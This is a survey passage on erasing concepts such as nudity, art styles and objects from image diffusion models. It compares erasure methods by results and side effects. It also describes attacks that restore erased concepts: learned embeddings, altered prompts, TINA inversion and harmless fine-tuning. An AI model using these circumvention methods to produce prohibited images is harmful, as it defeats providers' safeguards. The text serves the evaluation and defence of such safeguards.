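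Real token vectors are much longer, so they leave more room to satisfy many demands at once, but that room is still limited. Gandikota and colleagues took 1,000 artists and erased some while preserving the rest. The match between ordinary prompts and pictures, measured by CLIP score, barely changed with up to 50 artists erased. It fell slightly at 100, from 31.32 to 30.08, then dropped to 21.06 at 500 and 16.79 at 1,000.

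The formula also requires the second bracket to have an inverse. If the toy example listed only c, that matrix would have a row of zeros and therefore no inverse. *Empty SPACE* (2026) describes a third term in the objective that guarantees an inverse and helps preserve other concepts. MACE, another method related to UCE, trains a small add-on to the weights for each concept and merges the add-ons with a closed-form calculation. It can erase up to 100 concepts, according to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026), but training a separate add-on for each one takes a lot of computation.

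### Reversing what training taught

Another approach, gradient ascent, changes the weights to raise the error L = ‖n − e(x, c)‖² on images of the unwanted concept, whereas ordinary training lowers this error on captioned images. Each step changes the weights θ by +α∇L instead of −α∇L, where α is the step size.

The error that gradient ascent increases has no upper limit, so the objective never indicates that the model has forgotten enough. *SalUn* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes attempts to make a small diffusion model forget aeroplanes. The model had learned from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. Gradient ascent also spoiled its pictures of other classes, such as cars and horses. After further training on only the remaining classes, the model still drew aeroplanes.

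Task vectors reverse training by subtraction. A developer trains a copy of the model to draw more of the concept and records how far each weight has moved. This difference is the task vector, and the developer subtracts a multiple of it from the original weights:

θ_new = θ − λ(θ_concept − θ)

If a weight rises from 0.50 to 0.58 in the copy, then with λ = 1 it becomes 0.42 in the edited model. The subtraction does not refer to any prompt, so the edit is less tied to a particular word. But it subtracts everything the copy learned from its extra images, which for nudes could include ordinary facts about skin and posture.

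Fan and colleagues tried to limit such damage with SalUn (short for "saliency unlearning"), a method that chooses which weights to change. It uses the gradient of a forgetting loss to find the weights that matter most for the concept being erased, then trains only those. For harmful content, it trains the model to produce safe images when given the concept's prompt. The selection of weights is fairly broad in practice. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that using SalUn to erase parachutes from Stable Diffusion 1.4 involved 40% of the model's parameters.

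### Training against prompts that bring the concept back

A model that has learned to avoid "nudity" may still respond to some other string of words. Adversarial training makes the search for such strings part of the edit. AdvUnlearn, which *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2024) introduced, solves one optimisation problem inside another:

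minimise over θ: L_erase(θ, c_adv) + γL_retain(θ)

Here c_adv is the altered prompt that best brings the concept back with the current weights θ. The inner problem finds this prompt, the outer problem changes the weights so that the prompt no longer works, and the search then repeats. L_retain penalises changes in how the model handles a list of ordinary prompts, and γ sets the strength of this penalty. The term was introduced in the paper because adversarial training alone made the model noticeably worse at ordinary pictures.

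AdvUnlearn edits the text encoder, which gave better robustness and better pictures than editing the denoising network. Developers can also use the edited encoder in other generators, an advantage Kim and Qi note for edited CLIP encoders in general, as long as the other generator still depends on CLIP. This portability is a drawback for open-weight models, because the denoising network is unchanged and users can swap the original encoder back in.

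RECE and STEREO apply the same idea to other parts of the model. RECE repeats a UCE-style edit, each time targeting token vectors that still produce the concept. STEREO gathers a varied set of adversarial prompts, then trains the denoising network against all of them at once. Resisting the prompts found in training shows only that the model withstands a stronger search than before.

### Safe Latent Diffusion

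Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) leaves the weights alone and applies a reversed direction while the picture is forming. Besides the user's prompt c, Schramowski and colleagues write a fixed description S of inappropriate content, a list of terms such as "hate", "violence" and "nudity". At each step the program computes

e = e(x) + w[e(x, c) − e(x) − g]

g = μ[e(x, S) − e(x)]

The term g points towards the unwanted content, so subtracting it moves the picture away from that content. The factor μ is set separately for each number in the grid. It is zero wherever e(x, c) exceeds e(x, S) by at least a small threshold, because the prompt is assumed not to lead towards the unwanted content there. Elsewhere it grows with the gap between the two estimates, up to 1.

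Let e(x) be 0.20, e(x, c) 0.30 and w = 5 again, and let e(x, S) be 0.35. The prompt is close to the unwanted direction at this position, so if μ is at its limit, g is 0.15 and the estimate falls from 0.70 to 0.20 + 5 × (0.10 − 0.15) = −0.05. If e(x, S) were 0.10 instead, μ would be zero and the estimate would stay at 0.70.

Schramowski and colleagues apply this correction only after some initial steps, to preserve the image's overall composition. They also add momentum, which strengthens corrections that keep the same direction from step to step. SLD needs no training, and a provider can make it stricter or edit the list of terms at any time, but it requires a third noise estimate at each step. It also acts on every prompt, whether or not the prompt mentions anything prohibited.

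This may explain why SLD did so well in *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), a NeurIPS comparison of 13 methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The study used 5,637 prompts linked to nudity, violence and horror, and measured how much each method reduced the number of images that an automated judge classified as unsafe. SLD's strongest setting reduced the number by 92%, AdvUnlearn by 71%, SalUn by 64%, UCE by 26%, and the two versions of ESD by only 5% and 8%. Users of an open-weight model can switch SLD off, so its high score is mainly relevant to hosted services.

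The low figures for ESD, whose developers reported an 83% reduction in nudity, may reflect how it was tested. Chen and colleagues gave each text-based method one long list of keywords, from "nudity" to "exposed bone", and judged all three themes together. They suggest that ESD depends heavily on settings chosen for a particular concept. A published erasure rate therefore depends on the concept, the prompts and the judge as well as the method.

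### Damage to other images

Researchers also test the edited model on harmless prompts, because a model that produced only black squares would score perfectly on erasure. Li and colleagues compared their method, CeFlune, with 15 existing ones on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They erased six concepts one at a time: nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches, garbage trucks, parachutes and tench (a fish). The erasure rate is the share of images in which a detector did not find the requested concept. The CLIP column gives 100 times the cosine similarity between ordinary captions and the images generated from them.

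| Method | Share of parameters involved (parachute) | Time to erase (parachute) | Mean erasure rate, six concepts | Mean CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | – | 14.2% | 25.75 |
| UCE | 1.8% | 1.4 seconds | 68.7% | 25.65 |
| ESD | 76.5% | 3.5 hours | 86.0% | 24.99 |
| SalUn | 40.3% | 5.0 hours | 86.7% | 25.50 |
| SLD, strongest setting | None | None | 91.8% | 24.40 |
| RECE | 1.8% | 34 minutes | 92.0% | 24.34 |
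| AdvUnlearn | 0.7% | 53 hours | 93.5% | 25.25 |
| STEREO | 76.5% | 2.7 hours | 96.3% | 24.74 |
| CeFlune | 1.1% | 36 minutes | 96.8% | 24.57 |
| SAeUron | 4.9% | 31 minutes | 100.0% | 14.07 |

SAeUron uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks the model's internal activity into separate features, to find and block the ones tied to the target concept. It erased every target, but its CLIP score fell sharply. When the target was Van Gogh's style, the detector found no apple, cup, sofa, bicycle or dog in any of the images meant to show one. The model had apparently stopped following prompts. Li and colleagues ran these comparisons while promoting a rival method, so SAeUron might do better with different settings.

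The averages also hide some bad individual results. CeFlune's score for ordinary captions fell to 19.58 after it erased parachutes, and RECE's fell to 17.59 after it erased tench. The detector counted bare feet, bellies and armpits as nudity, so some of the nudity failures may have been pictures that few providers would prohibit.

Erasing a concept tends to do the most damage to similar concepts. After ESD removed Van Gogh's style, the detector missed the requested style in 37% of pictures in the styles of five other artists, including Monet and Munch, compared with 6% for the original model. Everyday objects were unaffected. UCE did less harm to the other artists' styles, with 13% missed, but erased Van Gogh's style from only 44% of the pictures. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) also tested the effect on concepts that should have stayed, and concluded that existing techniques do not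 preserve a model's quality well enough.

The concept most closely related to nudity is the rest of the human body. Chen and colleagues compared how much each method reduced detections of breasts, genitals and buttocks with how much it reduced detections of feet, armpits and bellies. A well-targeted method should reduce the first group much more. AdvUnlearn reduced the first group by 10 percentage points more than the second, while SalUn reduced it by 6 points less. Chen and colleagues attribute SalUn's result to its training on unsafe images, which led the model to associate the whole body with nudity.

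Erasing nudity from a model can also worsen its pictures of things other than people. In *Erasure or Erosion?*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) used 16 methods to remove nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then tested the models on prompts such as "a green banana and a brown dog". A correct picture must include both objects and give each the right colour, which researchers call attribute binding. Averaged over the methods, scores fell by 41% for the position of one object relative to another, 29% for colour, 26% for texture and 23% for the number of objects, but only 10% for shape. On a second benchmark, used to test 12 of the methods, scores fell by 19% for counting and 37% for prompts with two objects.

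A few very destructive methods account for much of these averages. EraseDiff cut the original model's mean score on the first benchmark by 84%, and Scissorhands cut it by 63%. The model fine-tuned with SalUn often drew brick walls instead of what the prompt requested. The figures for position also start from a low base, because the original model was already poor at placing objects.

Komaei Koma and colleagues describe a consistent trade-off between erasing nudity and keeping these skills, and most of their results show it. AdvUnlearn suppressed nudity in every test image but lost 37% of the mean score, while a gentler method called SPM kept the full score but suppressed nudity in only 59% of cases. ACE was an exception, suppressing nudity 99.5% of the time with the same mean score as the original model, although it became about 31% worse at spatial relations. A method can therefore suppress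 nudity under ordinary prompts without severe damage to these skills. Wang and colleagues' theorem concerns robust erasure, which is a stricter requirement.

Common measures of image quality can miss the harm done by safety fine-tuning. After AdvUnlearn, the generated pictures still resembled photographs but often left out one of the objects in the prompt. Yet FID, which compares the overall statistics of generated and real pictures, rose only slightly, from 17.87 to 18.48 (lower is better).

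### Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX

Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, an open-weight model from Black Forest Labs, use a transformer and a training scheme called flow matching. The network predicts a velocity, the direction in which the noisy latent should move next, instead of estimating the noise. Li and colleagues list 22 earlier methods, but they found published tests or official code for only five of them on FLUX and only one on Stable Diffusion 3.

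The ESD target carries over if velocities replace noise estimates. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes a method that does this and also penalises attention to the concept's words. It also describes a training-free method that uses the difference between the velocities for the unwanted concept and for a harmless substitute. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) instead treats erasure as reward optimisation. A scorer rates the model's outputs, and training changes the weights to make highly rated outputs more likely, much as developers train language models on people's preferences. This targets the images the model generates rather than one particular noise estimate, but the reward does not favour removing anything the scorer fails to detect.

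Results on the older models did not predict results on the newer ones. In Li and colleagues' tests, the unedited Stable Diffusion 3 had a mean erasure rate of 31%, partly because the team had chosen prompts that worked well on version 1.4. UCE raised this only to 35%, and for nudity it did slightly worse than no edit. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* counts UCE as applicable to any architecture with linear cross-attention projections, but that doesn't ensure that it works. The transformer in Stable Diffusion 3 updates the text vectors from layer to layer, which may be why an edit designed for fixed vectors had so little effect.

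ESD reached 96% on Stable Diffusion 3, but it lowered the mean CLIP score from 25.37 to 21.36, and to 14.54 when the target was Van Gogh's style. SalUn, which was very destructive in the nudity tests on version 1.4, reached 93% with no loss in CLIP score. EraseAnything, designed for FLUX, reached 62% on Stable Diffusion 3. CeFlune compares each layer's response to the concept with its response to an empty prompt and retrains only the layers where the two differ. It reached 97% on Stable Diffusion 3 and 93% on FLUX, but only 75% on SDXL, an older model.

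These figures are for erasing one concept at a time, but a provider would want to block many. When Li and colleagues used CeFlune to erase five concepts together from Stable Diffusion 1.4, the mean erasure rate fell from 96% to 84%. The rate for nudity fell from 94% to 65%.

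## Evidence that erased models can still draw the erased concept

Most of the erasure rates in the last section come from ordinary prompts, the weakest test of whether a model has lost a concept. In 2023, two groups with access to the weights showed that models that passed this test could still draw the erased concept. Pham, Marshall and colleagues, in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods for Text-to-Image Generative Models*, trained a new word embedding on pictures of the erased concept until the model drew it again. Zhang, Jia and colleagues, in *To Generate or Not?*, searched for altered prompts that had the same effect. Later studies use both attacks as standard tests.

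Lu and colleagues combined them with probes that don't depend on finding the right words. Their team included developers of ESD, UCE and the task-vector method, so they were partly testing their own work. They used seven methods to erase ten objects, such as churches, parachutes and golf balls, and three art styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4. An image classifier then decided whether each new picture showed the erased object. The percentages below cover only the objects, because they judged styles by CLIP similarity. The classifier recognised the object in 78% of the original model's pictures, so the practical ceiling is 78%.

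### What each probe tests

Researchers optimise text inputs to test whether an erased model can still draw a concept after the concept's name has stopped working. Pham and colleagues used textual inversion, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and adjusts the vector of an invented word until prompts containing it produce pictures like a set of examples. Zhang and colleagues' attack changes the prompt itself, which gives it less freedom than adjusting a vector.

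Two other probes give the erased model part of a picture. In inpainting, the model fills a hole in the middle of an image of the concept. In completion, the original model begins a picture of the concept and stops after 5 or 10 of the 50 denoising steps, and the erased model finishes it. Completion tests whether the erased model can still develop the concept once something else has started it. If an erasure method only diverts the early steps away from the concept, the erased model should still be able to finish the picture.

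The last probe uses the ordinary prompt but adds extra random noise after each step. If an edit has taught the model to avoid a concept, the noise may disrupt that avoidance. Random noise contains no information about churches or parachutes, so this probe cannot supply the concept.

| Method | Ordinary prompts | Textual inversion | Altered prompts | Completion, 5 steps | Completion, 10 steps | Added noise | Unrelated objects |
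|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 26.8% | 42.7% | 62.1% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 21.0% | 37.8% | 54.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 16.6% | 32.5% | 36.9% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 7.2% | 36.5% | 45.4% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| Task vectors | 2.2% | 6.2% | 10.3% | 2.4% | 6.1% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.7% | 3.2% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
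| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 6.5% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

A lower figure means stronger erasure in every column except the last. The last column gives the classifier's accuracy on objects the team had not erased, where higher is better.

After UCE, prompts that name the object almost never produce it (4.4%). An optimised embedding brings it back in 71.2% of pictures, close to the original model's rate. When the original model runs the first ten steps and the edited model finishes the picture, the object appears in 62.1% of cases. UCE changes only the matrices through which words influence the picture, so it is unsurprising that the rest of the network can still draw the object. UCE also does little harm to unrelated objects, on which accuracy is 75.0%.

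The model erased with STEREO never produced the object under ordinary prompts, and textual inversion recovered it in only 6.3% of pictures. STEREO trains against optimised text inputs, so it should resist textual inversion well. This resistance extended only partly to pictures that the original model had started. The erased model completed the object in 3.2% of them when the original model had run five steps, and in 21.2% when it had run ten.

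Gradient ascent held up best overall, at 0.6% for both ordinary prompts and textual inversion and 3.2% for completion after ten steps. However, the classifier recognised only 52.2% of the unrelated objects that this model drew, so the low recovery rates might reflect general damage to its drawing ability. A rough calculation suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. If gradient ascent had erased no more deeply than UCE and had made all pictures worse in proportion, textual inversion should have recovered about 71.2 × 52.2/75.0, or 50%. The actual figure of 0.6% means that the model's ability to draw the erased objects was damaged far more than its ability to draw others.

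Even so, gradient ascent did not erase the concepts completely. Altered prompts recovered 6.5% of the objects, and Lu and colleagues show a case in which adding noise brought back a church after both text attacks had failed.

How robust RECE appears depends heavily on the attack used to test it. Textual inversion recovered the erased concept 58.2% of the time, compared with 7.2% for altered prompts, so a study that used only altered prompts would have found RECE fairly robust.

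The pictures that erased models draw in place of the concept also fit the distinction between avoidance and destruction. As Lu and colleagues strengthened gradient ascent and task vectors, the pictures moved steadily away from the original concept, but with ESD the change levelled off. Under ordinary prompts, gradient ascent's pictures had the highest CLIP similarity to the erased concept's name of any method (24.3, against 19.6 for STEREO), although the classifier almost never recognised the object. Destruction should produce pictures like these, which resemble the concept but not closely enough to be recognised.

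Inpainting accuracy was 61.7% to 69.1% for the erased models and 77.7% for the original, but these figures are misleading as evidence that every method failed. The classifier judged the whole picture, and the hole covered only about 19% of it, so the visible part may have been enough to identify the object. CLIP similarity inside the hole is more informative. It was 29.5 for the original model, 26.9 for UCE, 24.8 for gradient ascent and 22.7 for STEREO. The model erased with task vectors, which resisted textual inversion well, still filled in a recognisable piece of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*.

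The noise results need similar caution, because the team generated 24 pictures per prompt and kept the one with the highest CLIP similarity to the concept. Under ordinary prompts, UCE shows the object in 4.4% of single pictures. If 24 independent pictures each had that chance, at least one would show the object 66% of the time (1 − 0.956²⁴). The true figure is probably lower because real prompts vary in difficulty, but the comparison should still be with the best of 24 ordinary pictures. The noise column therefore does not establish that the extra noise itself recovered anything.

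### Learned embeddings and inverted latents

Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *M-ErasureBench*, tested two kinds of input that people already use to personalise and edit images. One is a learned embedding, as in textual inversion. The other is an inverted latent, a starting grid from which the model would redraw an existing picture, found by running the generator backwards from that picture.

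One study erased ten everyday classes, such as aeroplanes, dogs and ships, from Stable Diffusion 1.4 using ESD, UCE and Receler, which trains against adversarial prompts. An object detector checked each generated picture for the erased class, and found it in 96.1% of the original model's pictures under ordinary prompts.

| Input to the erased model | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
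| Adversarial prompt | 66.7% | 36.9% | 14.8% |
| Embedding learned on the original model | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| Embedding learned on the erased model | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Latent inverted on the original model, empty prompt | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |
| Latent inverted on the erased model, empty prompt | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |

The rates for ordinary prompts are much higher than in Lu and colleagues' study, which used a different judge and different objects. Some of Weng and colleagues' classes are also very broad. After ESD, for instance, the detector still found an automobile in 59% of pictures but a bird in 10%.

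Receler withstood the adversarial prompts completely, but its rate rose to 56.0% with embeddings learned on the erased model and to 94.4% with inverted latents. Like STEREO, it was more resistant to the kind of input it was trained against than to other kinds.

An attacker does not always need the erased weights. In Weng and colleagues' black-box setting, the attacker prepares an embedding or latent on the original Stable Diffusion, which is public, and then gives it to the erased model. Embeddings prepared this way worked less well, though a modified version of the attack raised the success rate to 74.0% for ESD and 54.2% for UCE. The attacker must still be able to give the erased model an embedding or starting latent, which a hosted service that takes only text does not allow.

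The 95.2% result for UCE with a latent from the original model is probably weak evidence about whether the erased knowledge remains. UCE changes how the model responds to words, and the prompt here was empty, so the edited model should behave almost exactly like the original. The original would redraw the picture from a latent it had produced itself. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that an inverted latent inherently preserves information about the concept.

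The paper's proposed defence also suggests that much of the object may have come from the latent. At one step of generation, the defence locates the part of the picture that corresponds to the erased concept and replaces that part of the latent with fresh noise. For latents inverted on the erased models, this reduced the detection rate to 35.1% for ESD, 42.2% for Receler and 54.4% for UCE. But this result is suggestive at most, because an unerased model would probably also lose the object if someone replaced that region with noise and gave the model no prompt.

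### Regenerating pictures without a prompt

In *TINA*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an attack that uses no text. It takes a picture of the erased concept from the original model and inverts it on the erased model with an empty prompt. Ordinary inversion is inaccurate without a prompt because small errors accumulate, so TINA corrects the latent at each step. The erased model then generates a picture from the resulting latent, again with an empty prompt.

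TINA recovered nudity in 71% to 98% of test cases across eight erasure methods, as measured by the nudity detector NudeNet. Against AdvUnlearn, it succeeded in 79% of cases, compared with 23% for the altered-prompt attack. Xiang and colleagues took this as proof that current methods merely obscure concepts.

The same team weakened that conclusion a few months later in *TINA+* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which ran TINA on an untrained network with random weights. TINA "recovered" Van Gogh's style in 60% of 50 test cases and a celebrity's face in 88%, while ordinary inversion reached 48% and 86%. In the earlier paper, TINA had recovered Van Gogh's style from the STEREO model in only 44% of cases, so the untrained network outscored a trained one that supposedly retained the concept.

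An extreme example shows how this can happen. Let a be the share of the original signal that remains at a given step, which falls from 1 for a clean picture to nearly 0 at the end of the noising process. Proper noising turns the picture's latent z₀ into

z = √a·z₀ + √(1 − a)·n

where n is random noise. Inversion instead shrinks the latent at each step and adds a multiple of the network's own noise estimate. If the network always estimated zero, nothing would be added, and inversion would give

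z = √a·z₀

This is a faint copy of the picture. Generation then reverses the shrinking by dividing by √a, which restores the whole picture. The classifier recognises a Van Gogh that the attacker supplied and the network did nothing to produce.

TINA+ guards against such paths by monitoring the latent's energy, which is the sum of the squares of its numbers. Under proper noising, the expected energy is

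aS + (1 − a)D

where S is the energy of the clean latent and D is how many numbers it holds. With S = 12,000, D = 16,000 and a = 0.01, the expected energy is 15,960. A faint copy would have an energy of only 120. TINA+ steers its search away from latents whose energy falls far below the expected value. With this restriction, it recovered neither the style nor the face from the random network in any of the 50 cases.

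TINA+ still succeeded on trained models. NudeNet detected nudity in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the erasure method. For churches, garbage trucks, parachutes and tench, the average success rate ranged from 75% to 90%. Xiang and colleagues also used ESD to erase parachutes from PixArt, a generator built on a transformer. Ordinary prompts never produced a parachute, but TINA+ recovered parachutes in 42 of 50 cases, so the result is not specific to the older network design.

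Activity inside the ESD models also suggests that they retain the concepts. The starting grids for the four objects looked much alike, but the activity they caused formed a separate cluster for each object. This is weak evidence, because a network forming pictures of churches and fish would probably respond to them differently even if it had learned neither.

### How far the results carry over to nudity

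Lu and colleagues did not test nudity, and the ten classes in M-ErasureBench are all animals or vehicles. Developers have tried to erase nudity since at least 2023, when Gandikota and colleagues tested ESD on it. Chen and colleagues still presented their 2025 comparison as the first systematic study of erasing prohibited content.

The most useful figures for nudity come from *VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). NudeNet often flagged censored or non-explicit pictures, so the study used a vision-language model to decide whether a picture contained recognisable explicit nudity. The table gives the share of cases that met this stricter test. "Altered prompts" is the attack from Zhang and colleagues, and "learned embedding" is the one from Pham and colleagues.

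| Model | Ordinary prompts | Altered prompts | Learned embedding | Inversion with TINA+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 35.6% | 39.8% | 3.5% | 42.4% |
| ESD | 2.5% | 5.6% | 46.5% | 39.0% |
| UCE | 0.0% | 7.7% | 14.8% | 41.5% |
| RECE | 0.8% | 2.1% | 21.8% | 41.5% |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.0% | 0.7% | 49.3% | 44.9% |
| SalUn | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 47.5% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 47.5% |
| VisualErase | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

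The altered-prompt results depend heavily on the choice of judge. In the TINA papers, which used NudeNet, this attack succeeded in 76% of cases for ESD and 79% for UCE. With the stricter judge, the rates are 5.6% and 7.7%. The success rate of learned embeddings fell less, from 75% to 46.5% for ESD and from 77% to 49.3% for AdvUnlearn.

Models with nudity erased, like those with objects erased, can pass tests with ordinary prompts and fail with other inputs, but the failure rates differ between concepts. With ESD, learned embeddings recovered Van Gogh's style in 8% of cases, tench in 40%, and nudity in 46.5% even under the stricter judge. Someone who had tested only the art style would have badly underestimated the risk. Nudity may be easier to recover because a nude shares much more with permitted pictures than a tench does, but differences in training and judging could also explain part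 of the gap.

The results for gradient ascent are the hardest to extend from objects to nudity. It was the most resistant method in Lu and colleagues' tests, but using it to erase even something as distinct as a golf ball made unrelated objects much less recognisable. Nudity is closely related to every picture of a person, so erasing it could well do more damage. The object results don't show whether a developer could push gradient ascent far enough to erase nudity and still have a usable model.

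A low attack success rate may only mean that the attack works badly, not that the model has lost the concept. In the top row of the table, the original model drew explicit nudity for 35.6% of ordinary prompts, yet the learned-embedding attack succeeded in only 3.5% of cases. Had an erased model scored 3.5%, it would have looked as if little of the ability remained.

### Finding the concept or supplying it

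Successful probes raise the opposite doubt, because an optimised embedding or a half-finished picture can itself supply the concept. Weng and colleagues describe textual inversion as a way for users to inject concepts from a few reference images. Someone can use it to make a frozen model draw their own cat, even though that cat was not in the training data. The model uses what it learned about cats in general, and an embedding might likewise produce a church by combining towers, stone walls and pointed windows.

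The differences between methods count against the strongest version of this objection, because the weights would matter much less if the input supplied everything. Lu and colleagues applied the same textual inversion to every model, and it recovered 71.2% of objects after UCE but only 0.6% after gradient ascent. The gap was similar for completion, at 62.1% against 3.2%. But these gaps do not show what the weights contribute. UCE may have kept the concept itself or the related features from which an embedding can assemble it, and gradient ascent may have damaged both.

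The objection is stronger against inversion. A latent in Stable Diffusion 1.4 contains more than 16,000 numbers, compared with hundreds in a word embedding, so it can specify a particular picture in detail. The nudity results are what one would expect if the latents were doing this. The stricter judge counted between 39.0% and 47.5% of cases for the earlier erasure methods, against 42.4% for the unerased model, even though these methods change very different parts of the network. The percentages imply 118 test pictures per model. If so, the highest score exceeds the unerased model's by only six pictures.

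These methods may all have left the model's visual knowledge of nudity intact, or the result may depend mostly on the picture the attacker starts from. SalUn makes the second explanation more plausible, because inversion produced nudes from its badly damaged model at least as often as from the original.

The control suggested earlier, a trained model that never learned the concept, would settle the matter. A researcher could train two models on the same images, except that one set contains no churches, then erase churches from the other model and run the same probe on both. If p_original, p_erased and p_never are the success rates for the original, erased and never-taught models, the share of the ability that survived erasure is roughly

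(p_erased − p_never) / (p_original − p_never)

Suppose a probe succeeds 78% of the time on the original model and 71% on the erased one. If it succeeds 5% of the time on the model that never learned churches, about 90% of the ability has survived erasure. If it succeeds 65% of the time on that model, only about 46% has survived, and the probe itself accounts for most of the erased model's 71%. Training such a pair at Stable Diffusion's scale would be expensive, but small models like those of Park and colleagues would be enough for simple objects.

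None of the experiments above includes this control. Lu and colleagues compare their erased models only with the original. The random network in *TINA+* comes closer, and it exposed a serious flaw in the earlier attack, but it can't draw anything, including basics such as edges, skin and light. The failure of TINA+ on that network shows that the attack needs a trained model, but not that the model must have been trained on the concept.

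VisualErase shows that TINA+ can also fail on a working generator. Xiang and colleagues trained the model to turn noisy pictures of nudes into clothed versions of the same scene, both with the original prompt and with an empty one. TINA+ then recovered no nudity, while the model's CLIP score on ordinary captions stayed at the original's 26.6. Training with the empty prompt made the difference. In tests with Van Gogh's style, TINA+ still succeeded 66% of the time after training with only the original prompt, but 2% of the time after training with only the empty one. However, this model can't serve as the missing control, a model that never learned to draw nudes, because its training blocked the route that TINA+ uses.

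The objection applies least to text prompts, because a short string of tokens carries very little information about what a picture should look like. In Weng and colleagues' tests, adversarial prompts raised ESD's rate from 26.5% to 66.7% and UCE's from 18.5% to 36.9%. *VisualErase* tested another prompt attack for nudity, which reached 20.0% with ESD and 8.4% with UCE under the stricter judge. The models must have supplied most of what appeared in those pictures, so ESD and UCE suppress the concept without removing it. The evidence against AdvUnlearn comes mainly from learned embeddings, which recovered nudity about half the time. Almost all the evidence that SalUn and STEREO retain nudity comes from inversion, and without the control it is impossible to say how much they retain.

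## Whether erasure survives further training

People who download an open-weight model often train it further, usually to teach it an art style, a product or what their dog looks like. Most use harmless images and don't intend to restore an erased concept, but the training can restore it anyway. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) named this effect concept resurgence and measured it for seven erasure methods.

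### Fine-tuning on harmless images

Suriyakumar and colleagues erased a concept from Stable Diffusion 1.4, fine-tuned the edited model for 1,000 steps on images that did not show the concept, and compared what ordinary prompts produced before and after fine-tuning.

They set four tasks, each scored by a different model. In the first, they erased 100 celebrities at once, and the score is the share of portraits in which a face classifier's top prediction was the celebrity named in the prompt. In the second, they erased Iron Man, then asked a vision-language model whether he was in the picture and whom it showed, counting either a yes or the right name as a match. In the third, they erased automobiles, ships and birds together and used CLIP to check whether each picture showed the requested object. The fourth covered hate, self-harm, violence and harassment, but not nudity. It used prompts from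 I2P, and the score is the share of pictures flagged by Q16, an automated classifier of inappropriate images.

Each cell below gives the score before and after fine-tuning. Lower scores mean stronger erasure.

| Method | Celebrities | Iron Man | Objects | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.144 → 0.950 | 0.000 → 0.100 | 0.192 → 0.990 | 0.547 → 0.840 |
| SDD | 0.556 → 0.965 | 0.000 → 0.100 | 0.000 → 0.355 | – |
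| EraseDiff | 0.000 → 0.693 | 0.000 → 0.367 | 0.002 → 0.995 | 0.317 → 0.876 |
| Scissorhands | 0.075 → 0.893 | 0.000 → 0.133 | 0.399 → 0.999 | 0.403 → 0.848 |
| SalUn | 0.363 → 0.939 | 0.000 → 0.100 | 0.831 → 0.913 | 0.840 → 0.872 |
| MACE | 0.042 → 0.391 | 0.100 → 0.267 | 0.045 → 0.033 | 0.275 → 0.319 |
| UCE | 0.001 → 0.004 | 0.000 → 0.000 | 0.023 → 0.030 | 0.649 → 0.670 |

SDD (Safe self-Distillation Diffusion) has no score for unsafe content because the erasure left the model unable to draw anything.

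EraseDiff had almost completely erased the three objects, but harmless fine-tuning brought them back in 99.5% of pictures. The celebrities erased by ESD returned nearly as fully. SalUn's model still drew the objects in 83% of pictures before any fine-tuning, so its high score in the table mostly reflects incomplete erasure. After MACE, celebrities returned moderately and objects did not return. In a smaller test, ten celebrities erased by MACE began to return after just 20 training steps.

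The fine-tuning images were harmless, but some were loosely related to what had been erased. The celebrity task used images of ten other celebrities, and the Iron Man task used images of other fictional characters. The celebrity result may therefore be partly due to training on generating faces from famous names. The object tasks are a better test of unrelated training because their fine-tuning images showed things like trout, roses and lobsters.

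Unlike the other methods' scores, UCE's hardly change. For unsafe content, this is little evidence of durability, because UCE had erased very little in the first place. The team had chosen prompts for which Q16 flagged at least 70% of sample pictures, and after UCE it still flagged 64.9%. For celebrities, the erasure did last, even when the team fine-tuned all of the UCE model's weights. When they trained only a small add-on to the weights (a common technique called LoRA), they found no return at all. Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest that UCE is stable because it directly rewrites what a name produces in the cross-attention layers. But in Lu and colleagues' tests, learned embeddings recovered more objects after UCE than after any other method. A model can therefore still be able to generate a face even if harmless training doesn't restore the link between the face and its name.

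Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025), in *SPQR*, ran a similar test on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with eleven methods and several sets of harmful prompts. Their robustness scores do not match their published formula, so the ranking is more useful than the values. After fine-tuning on general harmless images, RECE and UCE kept the most safety, while AdvUnlearn and Forget-Me-Not kept the least. AdvUnlearn's adversarial training evidently did not protect it against changes to its weights. EraseDiff and SalUn ranked just behind UCE, although both did badly in Suriyakumar and colleagues' tests, so a method's resistance depends on the concepts, the images and the judge.

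Fine-tuning also improved the image quality of all eleven models, so a developer who checked only image quality would have missed the loss of safety.

### Why harmless training can reach an erased concept

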